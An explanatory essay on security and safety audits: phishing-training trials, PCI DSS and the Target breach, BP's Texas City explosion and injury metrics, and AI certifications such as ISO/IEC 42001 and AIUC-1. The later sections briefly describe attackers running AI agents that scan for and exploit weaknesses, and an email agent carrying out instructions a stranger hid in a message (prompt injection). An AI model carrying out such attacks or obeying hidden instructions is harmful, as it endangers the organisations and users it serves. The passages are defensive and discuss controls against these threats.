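Some studies are more favorable to training. *The Utility of Information Security Training and Education on Cybersecurity Incidents* (Kweon, Lee and colleagues, 2021) analyzed data on 7,089 organizations in Korea and found that those with more security training had fewer security incidents. Incidents matter more than the clicks on imitation emails that the trials measured. However, organizations that spend more on training may also have better email filters and more security staff, and a correlation can't show which of these prevented the incidents.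 *Effect of Information Security Training and Services on Employees’ Compliance* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2018), a field experiment in Korea, found that training reduced how often employees opened spam, but for no longer than three months. If that result applied to phishing, a yearly course would have no effect for most of the year.

The content of the lesson may also matter. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied 17 rounds of simulated phishing at another university. They estimated that clicking on one email and seeing its lesson page raised the chance of clicking on the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The increase almost disappeared when the page discussed the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email exploited and also urged people to report such messages. Everyone who clicked was sent to a lesson, so they couldn't separate the effect of the lesson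 from that of the click. Still, the results give organizations a reason to test better pages before they give up on the method.

Together, the trials suggest that the usual forms of training are unlikely to have a large benefit, though they may have a small one. They provide less evidence about why organizations adopted the training. Ho and colleagues cite both a long line of favorable research and pressure from industry and regulators for actions that someone can verify. Many of the favorable studies took place in laboratories, where volunteers sometimes spent 15 minutes on a lesson. It was reasonable for managers to rely on these studies, but the fact that training can be audited may better explain why organizations have kept it.

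### What the researchers would fund instead

Ho and colleagues think an organization with limited money would probably get more protection from technical defenses, and they name hardware security keys and password managers that fill in a password only at the web address where it belongs. A hardware security key is a small device that an employee must use in addition to a password. Modern keys respond only to the genuine website, so a thief who steals the password through an imitation page still can't log in. Both defenses can protect employees who have already clicked and believe the page is real.

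Neither of these defenses prevents someone from paying a fake invoice or opening an infected attachment, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that both can be awkward to run and use. The San Diego trial did not test them, so the evidence for them comes from elsewhere. HHS already recommends a second login factor for email, in the same chapter as monthly phishing simulations, but its examples include a code sent by text message, which an employee can be tricked into typing into a fake page.

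Lain and colleagues tested a technical defense, a warning at the top of suspicious emails. Employees who saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times, 64% less than the 3,964 times for a group of about the same size that saw no warnings. The company put these warnings only on its simulated emails, so employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. In everyday use, warnings would also appear on some legitimate messages, and people might start to ignore them.

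The company also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, early enough for security staff to remove a real phishing email from other inboxes before many people had opened it. Training could still be useful if it taught people to report, but in Rozema and Davis's study it did not significantly raise the reporting rate, which was 9.7% with training and 8.9% without.

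## Payment-card audits and data breaches

Companies that accept payment cards must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and some cited it as a reason for keeping password expiry. The standard is a useful test of what audits achieve because assessors check companies against a long list of written controls, and criminals then try to break into the same companies.

### The standard and its assessors

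Visa led the program that produced the first version of the payment-card security standard in 2004. Two years later, it formed the PCI Security Standards Council with American Express, Discover, JCB and MasterCard. The standard applies to every organization that stores, processes or transmits card data. Its 12 requirements include building a secure network, protecting card numbers, keeping out malware and testing the defenses. *Compliance Cautions*, a study by Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2020, counted 851 separate controls in the 2016 edition.

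One to three specialists called Qualified Security Assessors carry out each audit. The frequency of audits depends on how many card transactions a company handles in a year. A company that fails can face monthly fines of $5,000 to $100,000 until it fixes the problem. If noncompliance leads to a breach, the company may lose the right to process card payments.

Many companies let some of their controls lapse after the assessor leaves. Verizon, a telecommunications company that sells these assessments and also investigates breaches, reported that only 29% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing (Verizon, 2015). The share that met every requirement at an interim check rose from 11.1% in 2012 to 55.4% in 2016, according to Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017). Verdict, a technology news site, reported that it was down to 37% three years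 later. A company can lose full compliance through one late review, so these figures don't show how serious the lapses were.

One assessor told Stevens and colleagues that companies often put off repairs, then assign one or two employees to work on them full time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection, finishing just in time. The multitask model predicts this pattern because the assessor measures the state of the controls during the audit and nobody measures their upkeep for the rest of the year.

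A company can also meet a requirement with a control that barely works. *Compliant, Yet Breached* (Chandola, 2017) describes an unnamed company that protected its card readers with locks and cameras, as the standard required. The finance department had refused to pay for good ones, so the locks opened easily and the cameras recorded nothing in the dark. Someone tampered with the readers and stole data.

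### From certificate to theft at Target

In September 2013, an outside assessor found that the part of Target's network that handled card data complied with the payment-card security standard. By mid-December, thieves had stolen the details of about 40 million cards from the US retailer, along with names, addresses and other personal information on up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports and expert analyses. Target had not finished its investigation, so some of the steps are uncertain.

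The attackers started with Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania that used Target's network for billing and project management. At least two months before the card theft began, they emailed malware to Fazio and stole its login. Fazio reportedly relied on a free security program made for individual consumers, which did not monitor for malware in real time.

The attackers entered Target's network on November 12 and moved from its outer systems to those that handled payments. Between November 15 and 28 they tested their malware on a few checkout terminals, and by November 30 they had infected most of them. The malware copied card details from each terminal's memory, where they were briefly unencrypted before the terminal sent them on.

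On November 30, the attackers also installed a program on one of Target's servers to move the stolen data out. Target's detection software, made by the security company FireEye, raised an urgent alert when the attackers installed this program and again when they updated it. Antivirus software from another company had flagged the same server around November 28. Target's security team did not react, and it had not turned on the setting that let FireEye's software delete malware automatically. The attackers began moving data out of the network on December 2, during business hours when traffic was heavy, and continued for about two weeks. Target learned of the breach from the US Department of Justice on December 12.

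Target's failure to act on the alerts probably mattered most. It already owned a control that could have stopped the theft, and the first alerts came before any data left its network. But the alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and staff who were used to false alarms could easily have ignored it. An assessor can confirm that a company has installed detection software, but not that its staff will respond to a particular alert two months later.

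Stronger separation between the systems that contractors used and the systems that handled cards might also have stopped the attackers sooner, as might a second login factor for contractors. Target rarely required a second factor of its smaller contractors, according to a former manager there. The standard required one for remote access to payment networks, but the billing system that Fazio used was not technically part of such a network, so Target could have left it protected by a password alone without breaking the rule.

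The attackers may also have used a default account that came with management software. The standard told companies to remove or change such accounts. If the attackers did use one, the assessor missed it, Target added it after September, or it was in a part of the network that the assessment did not cover. The committee's staff also suggested that Fazio could have trained its employees to recognize phishing emails, but the trials of such training give little reason to think it would have prevented the attack.

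### Weaknesses that full compliance leaves open

The Target case doesn't show whether the standard was too weak or Target failed to follow it. Stevens and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by assuming that a company followed every control exactly, then looking for what could still go wrong.

Their team of six examined three standards: the Internal Revenue Service's rules for protecting federal tax information, the 2016 edition of PCI DSS, and a security standard for the North American power grid. At least three researchers read each one line by line and noted any control that could leave an organization insecure if followed exactly. They dropped any issue they could not all agree on. They then rated how likely each problem was and how much damage it would do, and combined the two ratings into a level of risk.

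| Standard | Controls | Weaknesses found | Extremely high risk | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax information | 309 | 81 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 34 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 16 |
| Power grid | 79 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 3 | 25 | 60 | 60 |

Of the 46 weaknesses in the card standard, 29 were procedures it did not describe fully enough. For example, it relied on antivirus software alone to keep out malware. Ten others were requirements with vague or missing details. One of these set no deadline for fixing flaws found in a penetration test, in which testers try to break into a company's systems. Another weakness was that the safeguards applied only to the part of the network that held card data, so a company with no security elsewhere could pass. Stevens and colleagues thought attackers would seldom exploit this gap, since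 several other things had to go wrong too, but the attack on Target seems to have followed much the same route.

One of the low-risk findings shows how an audit can discourage a control. In two places, the standard required assessors to do extra checks only if the company had installed a particular safeguard, such as automated monitoring. A company worried about fines could avoid the checks by not installing the safeguard.

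The researchers tested their judgements by showing 49 of the weaknesses, including a larger share of the serious ones, to four compliance experts. The experts had seen 36 of them cause problems in practice, thought 10 were plausible and rejected three. All four had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists, which is how the researchers had read them.

The 148 weaknesses are ways a breach could happen, and the study did not count actual breaches. Organizations often do more than a standard asks. New York City's cyber command, where two of the experts worked, had a system that raised an alert whenever a new device joined its network, which closed one of the gaps in the tax standard. But the expert on the power-grid standard had audited some facilities that did only what the text required, and thought the fines encouraged this, because a company that looked harder might find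 violations and be fined for them even if it reported them itself.

The researchers contacted the Internal Revenue Service about its standard nine times over three months and received only automated replies. An organization that belonged to the PCI council passed their findings to the group drafting version 4 of the card standard. That group added one recommendation to its draft, to extend the safeguards beyond the part of the network that held card data, and was considering others. The expert who had helped write the power-grid standard said future working groups would discuss the findings, but the next revision was years away.

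None of the three standards had a way to report weaknesses in its text. US-CERT, the government team that handles reports of software flaws, replied that a report had to concern a specific piece of software. A mistake in a standard can therefore persist for years while auditors enforce it. The tax rules, for instance, still required password expiry.

### Whether compliance protects companies

A standard with gaps may still prevent many breaches. The best-known evidence that this one does comes from Verizon, which investigated nearly 300 card breaches between 2010 and 2016 and found that none involved a company that was fully compliant at the time.

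According to Vijayan (2015), the PCI council had made a stronger claim, that a fully compliant company cannot be breached. No breach could disprove this, because any breach would count as proof of noncompliance. By this argument, Target's September certificate was wrong or had gone out of date by November. That may be true, but it does little to help a company judge how much protection its own certificate offers.

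Verizon's finding is not circular in quite the same way, since its investigators examined each company's controls. If they had looked only as hard as ordinary assessors do, the result would be strong evidence that compliance protects companies. On average, about a third of companies were fully compliant at Verizon's interim checks between 2012 and 2016. If compliance gave no protection, we would expect roughly 100 of the 300 breached companies to have been compliant, but none were.

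But investigators who arrive after a theft know that something went wrong, and they can follow the thief's path to find it. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose every company has a 1 in 200 chance of failing each of the 851 controls, independently of the others, and an assessor notices only one failure in five. The assessor then finds any given control in order 99.9% of the time, so about 43% of companies pass (0.999⁸⁵¹). An investigator who notices every failure would find only about 1.4% fully compliant (0.995⁸⁵¹), or about four companies in 300, even though the breached companies in this example are no less secure than the others.

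The two groups also differ in size. Verizon mostly assessed Fortune 500 companies, according to eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Does Not Mean Companies Are Secure From Breaches*, while many of the breached companies were small businesses, which may be both less compliant and easier to breach.

Verizon's figures on compliance among breached companies are hard to reconcile. Verizon (2015) said that none of the companies whose breaches it had investigated in the previous ten years was compliant when breached. But in its report on breaches in 2011, Verizon put the noncompliant share at 96%, according to Out-Law (2012), so 4% were compliant. In an earlier report, covered by the news site eWeek, Verizon found breached organizations 50% less likely to be compliant than its ordinary clients, which also implies that some were compliant. Verizon may have defined compliance differently across reports, for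 instance by using a company's last assessment in one and the investigators' findings in another.

Comparing breached companies with ordinary clients is more informative than counting breached companies alone. Verizon (2017) also found that breached companies did worse on 10 of the 12 requirements, so the pattern doesn't depend only on the strict test of full compliance. These results make it likely that compliant companies suffer fewer breaches, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from the controls and how much from the money, staff and care that also help a company pass its assessment.

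*The State of Noncompliance in Cyber Risk Management*, a more recent study by the security research firm Cyentia, compared outside scans of tens of thousands of organizations' computer systems with nine standards, including PCI DSS and ISO 27001. Organizations that failed more of the compliance checks also had more high-risk flaws per machine. Cyentia did the study with RiskRecon, a business owned by Mastercard, which helped found the PCI council.

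This correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both measures come from the same scans. A single flaw, such as out-of-date software, could count as both noncompliance and a security risk. The study also counted flaws rather than breaches, and an external scan can't detect whether anyone responds to alerts. Depending on the standard, between 99.4% and 100% of the organizations had at least one finding that put their compliance in doubt. If nearly every company falls short somewhere, it is not surprising that Verizon found no fully compliant company among those that had been breached.

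None of Verizon's figures, Cyentia's figures or the Korean study of security training isolates the effect of a single control, which a manager with a limited budget most needs to know. A better study would follow similar companies that adopted a control at different times, count their breaches before and after adoption, and have people who did not know which companies had been breached judge whether the control was working. The randomized phishing trials came closer, but they measured clicks rather than breaches.

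### Known controls against AI-assisted attacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" since September 2026 in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combine cheap AI models with software that security teams built to test their own defenses. The resulting agents search everything a company has exposed to the internet and try one weakness after another. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which an agent given only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

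Three NCSC officials wrote on November 24 that good security practice could prevent nearly everything the agency had seen. None of the weaknesses was new, and organizations should have fixed many of them already. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had made the same point three weeks earlier, blaming vulnerabilities "that have been tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In these attacks, the control that organizations needed was usually a familiar one that they had not implemented.

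The officials gave an expert judgement about the attacks they knew of, and did not compare organizations that followed the advice with ones that didn't. The current tools are also easy to detect because they generate so much activity. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's warning that this may change if future tools are designed for stealth. The agency also considers "zero trust" good practice. In this design, systems verify every request, even from inside the network. Zero trust would have made it harder for the attackers at Target to move from one system to another, but a company that has never built such a network can't add it as easily as it can add another login step.

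On December 1, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organizations to reassess their risk, just after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that evaluates AI systems. The test contained no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that the agency advised organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. Both measures are familiar, but the speed is new for many companies. A company that leaves these fixes until the month before an assessment may still pass, but it will have been exposed for most of the year.

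## The Texas City refinery explosion and the measurement of injuries

An oil refinery can neglect its most dangerous equipment for years with few visible effects other than lower costs, whereas a company with weak computer security often finds out soon because criminals probe company networks every day. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured about 180. BP executives had recently praised the refinery's progress on safety, which they judged largely by how many workers got hurt.

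### Personal safety and process safety

After the explosion, BP set up an outside panel, chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, to review safety at its five US refineries. The Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which can hurt many people at once, including neighbors.

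| | Personal safety | Process safety |
|---|---|---|
| Typical accidents | Slips, falls, vehicle accidents | Escapes of flammable or toxic material, fires, explosions |
| Typical controls | Protective equipment, fall protection, work rules | Sound design, inspection, maintenance, alarms, pressure relief |
| Typical indicators | Injuries per 100 workers, days away from work | Leaks, failed alarms, overdue inspections |

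Lagging indicators count failures that have already happened, such as injuries or leaks, while leading indicators count signs of future trouble, such as overdue inspections. A refinery needs both personal safety, which covers accidents such as falls, and process safety, which covers failures of pipes and other equipment. In May 2004, a contractor at Texas City died in a fall that better pipe inspections would not have prevented.

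### How the tower overflowed

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traces the disaster to a 170-foot tower that separated flammable liquids. The night crew began filling it early on March 23, after a maintenance shutdown. The tower's level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. The crew filled the tower until the gauge read 99%, as crews often did, although the written procedure called for 50%. One high-level alarm sounded, but the backup alarm failed. By then the liquid was about four feet above the highest point the gauge could measure.

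The day crew resumed pumping liquid into the tower at 9:51 a.m. After a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full, the operator kept the tower's outlet valve closed, and almost no liquid came out for about three hours. The level gauge was badly calibrated, and its reading slowly fell as the tower filled. By 1:04 p.m. it showed about 8 feet of liquid when the tower held 158 feet. A glass tube for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to read for years.

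By then the operator had opened the outlet, but the hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the liquid coming in. The contents expanded and spilled over the top into a pipe. The weight of the liquid in the pipe raised the pressure enough to open three relief valves, which sent the liquid into a drum with a 113-foot vent stack that was open to the air. The drum was too small, and liquid shot out of the stack. It formed a cloud of vapor, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum.

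Several needed controls were missing or broken. A flare system would have caught the liquid in a large enough vessel and burned off the gas. In 2002, BP engineers proposed connecting the stack to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. BP's policy required managers to clear nonessential people from the area before a startup, but nobody did. An earlier safety review had concluded that the tower could not credibly overflow because it had a level gauge and an alarm. Yet the refinery never put these instruments on its list of critical equipment, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no record of work on the gauge in the previous five years.

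### What managers measured and paid for

The refinery's bonus plan weighted cost at 50% and safety at 10%. In 2003 and 2004, its only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, the number of work injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers a year. BP's version of the rate counted a death the same as an injury. Senior managers' contracts also covered fatalities, days away from work and vehicle accidents, but had no measure of process safety.

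By these measures, Texas City was improving. In July 2004, local managers told a visiting BP executive that the injury rate was their "best ever". That March, a ruptured pipe had caused a fire that did $30 million in damage, and in September hot water and steam killed two workers. BP still raised the site's bonus scores. One BP vice president said executives had considered intervening at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. On March 17, 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that its safety performance so far that year might be the best ever.

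The process-safety figures were getting worse. Leaks and other escapes of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004, according to the Baker Panel. Better reporting may explain some of that increase, but it does not explain why staff completed 95% of the actions due after process-safety reviews in 2002 and only 79% in 2004. The refinery's process safety manager pointed out that the completion rate had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. The multitask model predicts such a decline, although tight budgets could also have caused it.

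BP had reasons to use injury rates besides habit. Federal law already required it to record injuries, so calculating the rates took little extra work, and a standard formula made them easy to audit and compare across sites. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, also used injury rates to choose which sites to inspect. It concentrated on those with high rates, and so paid less attention to refineries like Texas City.

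Ignorance is a weaker explanation. In 2000, BP had a large fire and two other serious process incidents at its refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland. Three senior BP engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published the lessons in 2004 and warned that counting days away from work was a poor indicator of process safety.

Cost mattered at least as much. In 1999 BP told its refineries to cut costs by 25%, and it ordered another 25% cut for 2005, though the head of Texas City negotiated a smaller one. In July 2004 the refinery's managers presented a strategy of relying on "more people-dependent and operational controls" where possible instead of buying new equipment, and acknowledged that this left a smaller margin for human error. Workers reported 48,000 observations of one another's behavior that year under an expanded safety program. The observations rarely covered equipment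 or management, but the program needed far less capital than rebuilding process units.

Consultants from the Telos Group, who surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004, found another reason. An injury counted against the current manager, while the harm from neglected equipment might come later, "on someone else's watch". Workers told the consultants that managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophic accidents.

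### The warnings before the explosion

BP had information about the hazard before the explosion. In 2002, the director responsible for the site thought its equipment was "in complete decline" and commissioned a study. The study found more than 80 releases of flammable material in two years, warned of a major accident and recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance. Most of that money was for docks, storage tanks and utilities. A proposed follow-up study of the process units, where the explosion later occurred, never took place.

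The warnings continued with a 2003 audit that found the refinery's equipment in poor condition. In August 2004, the process safety manager told colleagues that Texas City accounted for over 90% of BP's refining losses from process accidents that year, and that such accidents were easy to ignore because they were infrequent. The refinery's safety plan of March 15, 2005, warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

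Warnings look clearer after a disaster. In *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits*, Le Coze and Dupré discuss this "retrospective fallacy" and cite a suggestion that most organizations run in a degraded state most of the time. If that is right, an investigator could find similar warnings at many plants that never explode.

The Baker Panel also examined BP's four other US refineries. All five had overdue inspections and tolerated serious departures from safe practice, so BP could not have predicted from these faults alone which refinery would explode. Texas City did stand out for the number of leaks it reported. None of the other four reported more than about 100 in any year from 2000 to 2005, although the refineries differed in size and may have counted leaks differently.

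### Why good annual figures say little about a rare disaster

Suppose a refinery has 30 ordinary injuries a year and can expect one disaster every 400 years. Each disaster would kill or injure 195 people, about as many as at Texas City. Managers then run a campaign against slips and falls but neglect the pipes and alarms. Ordinary injuries fall to 20 a year, and the risk of disaster doubles.

| | Before | After |
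|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disaster in any year | 1 in 400 | 1 in 200 |
| Chance of ten years without a disaster | 97.5% | 95.1% |
| Ordinary injuries per year | 30 | 20 |
| Long-run average of disaster casualties per year | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Long-run average of all casualties per year | 30.5 | 21.0 |

In 199 years out of 200, the refinery reports that injuries have fallen by a third. Even averaged over thousands of years, disasters included, total casualties would be nearly a third lower. An explosion with 195 casualties adds as much to the injury rate as 195 separate accidents, and ordinary accidents are so much more common that they make up most of the average.

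Counting disasters doesn't help either, because they are too rare. Suppose an inspector thinks a refinery's annual risk of disaster is equally likely to be 1 in 400 or 1 in 200. After ten years without a disaster, the inspector should raise the probability of the lower risk from 50% to only 50.6% (0.975 ÷ (0.975 + 0.951)). It would take almost 1,200 years without a disaster to reach 95%.

Leaks are more informative because they happen more often. If the refinery has 400 leaks a year and each has a 1 in 160,000 chance of becoming a disaster, it will have one disaster every 400 years on average. If the risk doubled because leaks rose to 800 a year, managers would notice within a couple of months. But the risk could also double if each leak became more dangerous, perhaps because an alarm had failed or someone had parked trailers beside a vent stack. The number of leaks would then stay the same,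 so managers would also need to check the alarms and the trailers.

### Whether safety audits find serious hazards

Audits are one way to make such checks, and OSHA's process-safety rule requires one every three years. Teams from other BP sites audited Texas City in 2001 and 2004. The teams had a week for each audit and looked mainly at management systems rather than at what workers did. Neither audit mentioned the unit that later exploded.

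The auditors nevertheless reported overdue inspections of relief valves, pressure vessels and piping in both years. In 2004 they also found that the refinery had no engineering calculations for many of its relief valves, and that people had known about the gap for about ten years. Engineers need these calculations to know whether a relief system can handle an overflow, and the drum at Texas City could not. The auditors had found part of the danger, but BP was slow to correct it. The Baker Panel found that BP's auditors reported late inspections or tests at one or more of its US refineries every year from 2000 to 2005.

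In December 2005, a huge fire broke out at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. According to Allford's *The process safety audit*, Britain's safety regulator found that audits there had checked whether safety systems existed but not whether anyone used them or whether they worked. An Australian government commission had earlier criticized audit tools for focusing on tangible hazards at the expense of hidden, long-term ones.

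Allford also describes a survey of large companies in the European Process Safety Centre, an industry body. Two-thirds of them covered process safety within general audits of safety, health and the environment, and auditors who know all of these subjects well can be hard to find. Auditors also have trouble observing dangerous work that happens only occasionally, such as starting up or shutting down a unit. The Texas City tower had started up only 19 times in the five years before the explosion, so a one-week audit would probably have missed every startup.

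It is harder to say how often audits find serious hazards in general. In *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) examined what investigators mean when they blame poor auditing for an accident. They note that organizations rely on safety audits even though few researchers have studied how well audits work. Accident reports can show how audits fail but not how often, because nobody investigates accidents that audits prevented. Le Coze and Dupré also found few studies of auditing. In one of them, Chaplin and Hale were fairly positive about a safety rating system at a petrochemical company, but suggested it would work less well in organizations that had to improvise or kept few written records.

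### Making process safety measurable

The refining industry's response suggests that the problem at Texas City was a poor choice of measures, and that companies can fix it by choosing better ones. The Baker Panel recommended that BP work with regulators, unions and other companies on a common set of leading and lagging indicators for process safety. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, published a standard, Recommended Practice 754, which sorts indicators into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 count escapes of material, with the more serious ones in Tier 1. Tier 3 counts the times a process needed its safety systems or went outside its safe limits. Tier 4 covers the upkeep of controls, such as whether inspections and promised repairs happen on time.

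BP could have collected much of this information before the explosion. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the tower's level gauge in over three-quarters of startups. The refinery's computers stored the readings, but managers did not review them. If BP had counted each of these startups as a Tier 3 event, it would have had more than a dozen warnings about the hazard that killed 15 people. Measuring the neglected task is one of the remedies Holmstrom and Milgrom suggested.

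Attention seems to change the numbers. Overdue inspections at Texas City fell from 1,788 in 2004 to 133 in 2005, the year of the explosion, before rising to 319 by July 2006. This is weak evidence that the indicators themselves had an effect, because BP was also under intense public pressure and was spending more on its refineries.

It is still unclear whether the new indicators have prevented disasters. The United States has about 130 refineries. If each had a 1 in 400 chance of disaster every year, we would expect about five disasters in 15 years, or two or three if the indicators had halved the risk. But even if the indicators had no effect, there would be about a 14% chance of two or fewer disasters. A real comparison would be harder, since equipment, regulation and staffing also changed over the period.

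By 2025, recipients had satisfied 25 of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 26 recommendations from Texas City, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025). This count shows that companies and regulators acted, but it doesn't measure how much safer refineries became. The board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects Texas City with a 2022 naphtha release and fire that killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio. Toledo was one of the five refineries the Baker Panel had reviewed, and leaks there were already increasing in 2005.

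Process-safety indicators can also be wrong, or lead managers to improve the number instead of the plant. At BP, some refineries counted an overdue piping system as one item, while others counted every point on the pipe where an inspector should have measured its thickness. BP's Whiting refinery in Indiana gave the Baker Panel inconsistent piping figures on three occasions. The Cherry Point refinery in Washington State reported no overdue inspections from 2000 to 2004 and five in 2005, but BP's own auditors found 207 valves, tanks and vessels overdue for inspection there in 2002. The two figures for 2002 may refer to different dates, but the Panel's consultants also found overdue inspections when they visited, and the Panel doubted that Cherry Point's figures were valid.

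## Security certificates extended to AI, and the Delve reports

BP's auditors reported to BP, which owned the refineries and could act on what they found. Software companies, by contrast, commission security audits largely to show customers the results. A hospital buying scheduling software can't inspect the seller's computers, so it asks for an outside auditor's report. The two most familiar documents of this kind are the SOC 2 report and the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and both now have counterparts for AI.

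### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 attest

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria for SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2), and a licensed accounting firm has to sign each report. Every report covers security, and a company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. The criteria are general, so each company chooses its own controls to meet them. The AICPA also lists points to consider under each criterion, but Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company doesn't need a control for every point. The company and its auditor decide whether its controls are enough.

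A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. If a company has a rule about closing departing employees' accounts, a Type I auditor would check that a procedure exists, and a Type II auditor would also check whether it was followed for a sample of departures. Even a Type II report confirms only that particular controls worked for a limited time, and Jeff Brown, quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), says it "was never meant to be a security guarantee".

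An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate attests that a company has a working management system for information security. The company must assess its risks, choose controls, check that they work and fix what doesn't. An annex to the 2022 edition lists 93 controls, and the company has to justify leaving any of them out. Customers usually see only a short certificate, whereas a SOC 2 Type II report lists each control, how the auditor tested it and the result.

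Both standards are voluntary, but many large customers won't buy from a company that has neither document. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) describes purchasing departments that demand a SOC 2 report and stop asking questions once they have it. Chio runs a company that sells tools for assessing suppliers, and so has an interest in persuading purchasing departments to ask more.

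### How ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST adapted security standards to AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for managing AI. It has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001, so a company that already has an internal audit program, a system for keeping documents current and regular management reviews can extend them to AI. An auditor checks the company against clauses 4 to 10, since clauses 1 to 3 contain only the scope, references and definitions.

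| Clause | What the auditor examines | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | A written statement of what the system covers and whether the company develops, supplies or uses AI | Which products and models to include |
| 5. Leadership | An AI policy backed by top management, and assigned responsibilities | What the policy promises |
| 6. Planning | Methods for assessing risks and effects on people and society, and a plan for dealing with the risks | How much risk is acceptable |
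| 7. Support | Staff skills, resources and up-to-date documents | How many people and how much money the work needs |
| 8. Operation | Records showing that the company carried out its assessments and plans | How often to repeat them, and which tests to run |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measurements, internal audits and management reviews | What to measure |
| 10. Improvement | Records showing that the company corrected failures | Which corrections to make |

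An annex lists 38 controls for AI, including ones for the quality of training data, testing before release, event logs and ways for staff to report concerns. As with the security standard, a company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission.

The standard includes no test of how dangerous a model is and sets no level of danger at which a company must withhold it. Suppose two developers measure how much their models help a novice grow a dangerous virus. One will withhold a model that doubles the novice's chance of success, while the other will release anything short of a tenfold increase. Both could earn the certificate if they set their limits through a documented process and kept to them, though an auditor might object if a developer ignored the danger altogether.

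Some prominent AI developers hold the certificate. Amazon Web Services announced in November 2024 that it had one for services including Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models. Anthropic, the frontier developer behind the Claude models, announced its own in January 2025. Smaller companies hold it too, including Fieldguide, which makes audit software and also has a SOC 2 Type II report.

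NIST, the US standards agency whose password advice many universities were slow to follow, is adapting its catalog of security and privacy controls to AI. The catalog, Special Publication 800-53, is the basis for protecting US federal computer systems. In August 2025 NIST proposed five AI "overlays", which select controls from the catalog and explain how to apply them to a particular technology. They cover generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

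An overlay can adapt a familiar control to what AI systems need. The catalog already includes "least privilege", the rule that an account should have only the permissions its work requires. Under this rule, an AI agent that reads email might be allowed to draft a payment but not send it. The agent would then be less able to carry out instructions that a stranger hid in an email. But the overlays cover the security of AI systems, not whether a developer should release a model that could help someone build a weapon.

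### The case for starting from known standards

Auditors and their clients already understand the terms in these standards, and accounting firms have staff who know how to collect evidence and write up exceptions. "Most organizations already rely on SOC reports to validate their systems," a representative of Canada's accounting profession said in Lexpert's *Accountants can help allay privacy, bias, misuse issues arising from AI*. Accountants would profit from this new work, but they are right that training a new profession would take years.

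Many of the old controls also protect against serious AI hazards. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Restricting access to the weights and logging each use would make theft harder, and SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 auditors routinely check controls like these.

Accounting firms have been quick to take up AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents launched in 2025 by a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The standard has more than 50 controls and covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that existing certifications don't cover that risk. Certified companies must have testers attack their agents every quarter and pass a yearly review of their other controls,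 according to the Cloud Security Alliance. When the accounting firm Sensiba announced its provisional accreditation, five other firms were already in the program, including BDO and Grant Thornton.

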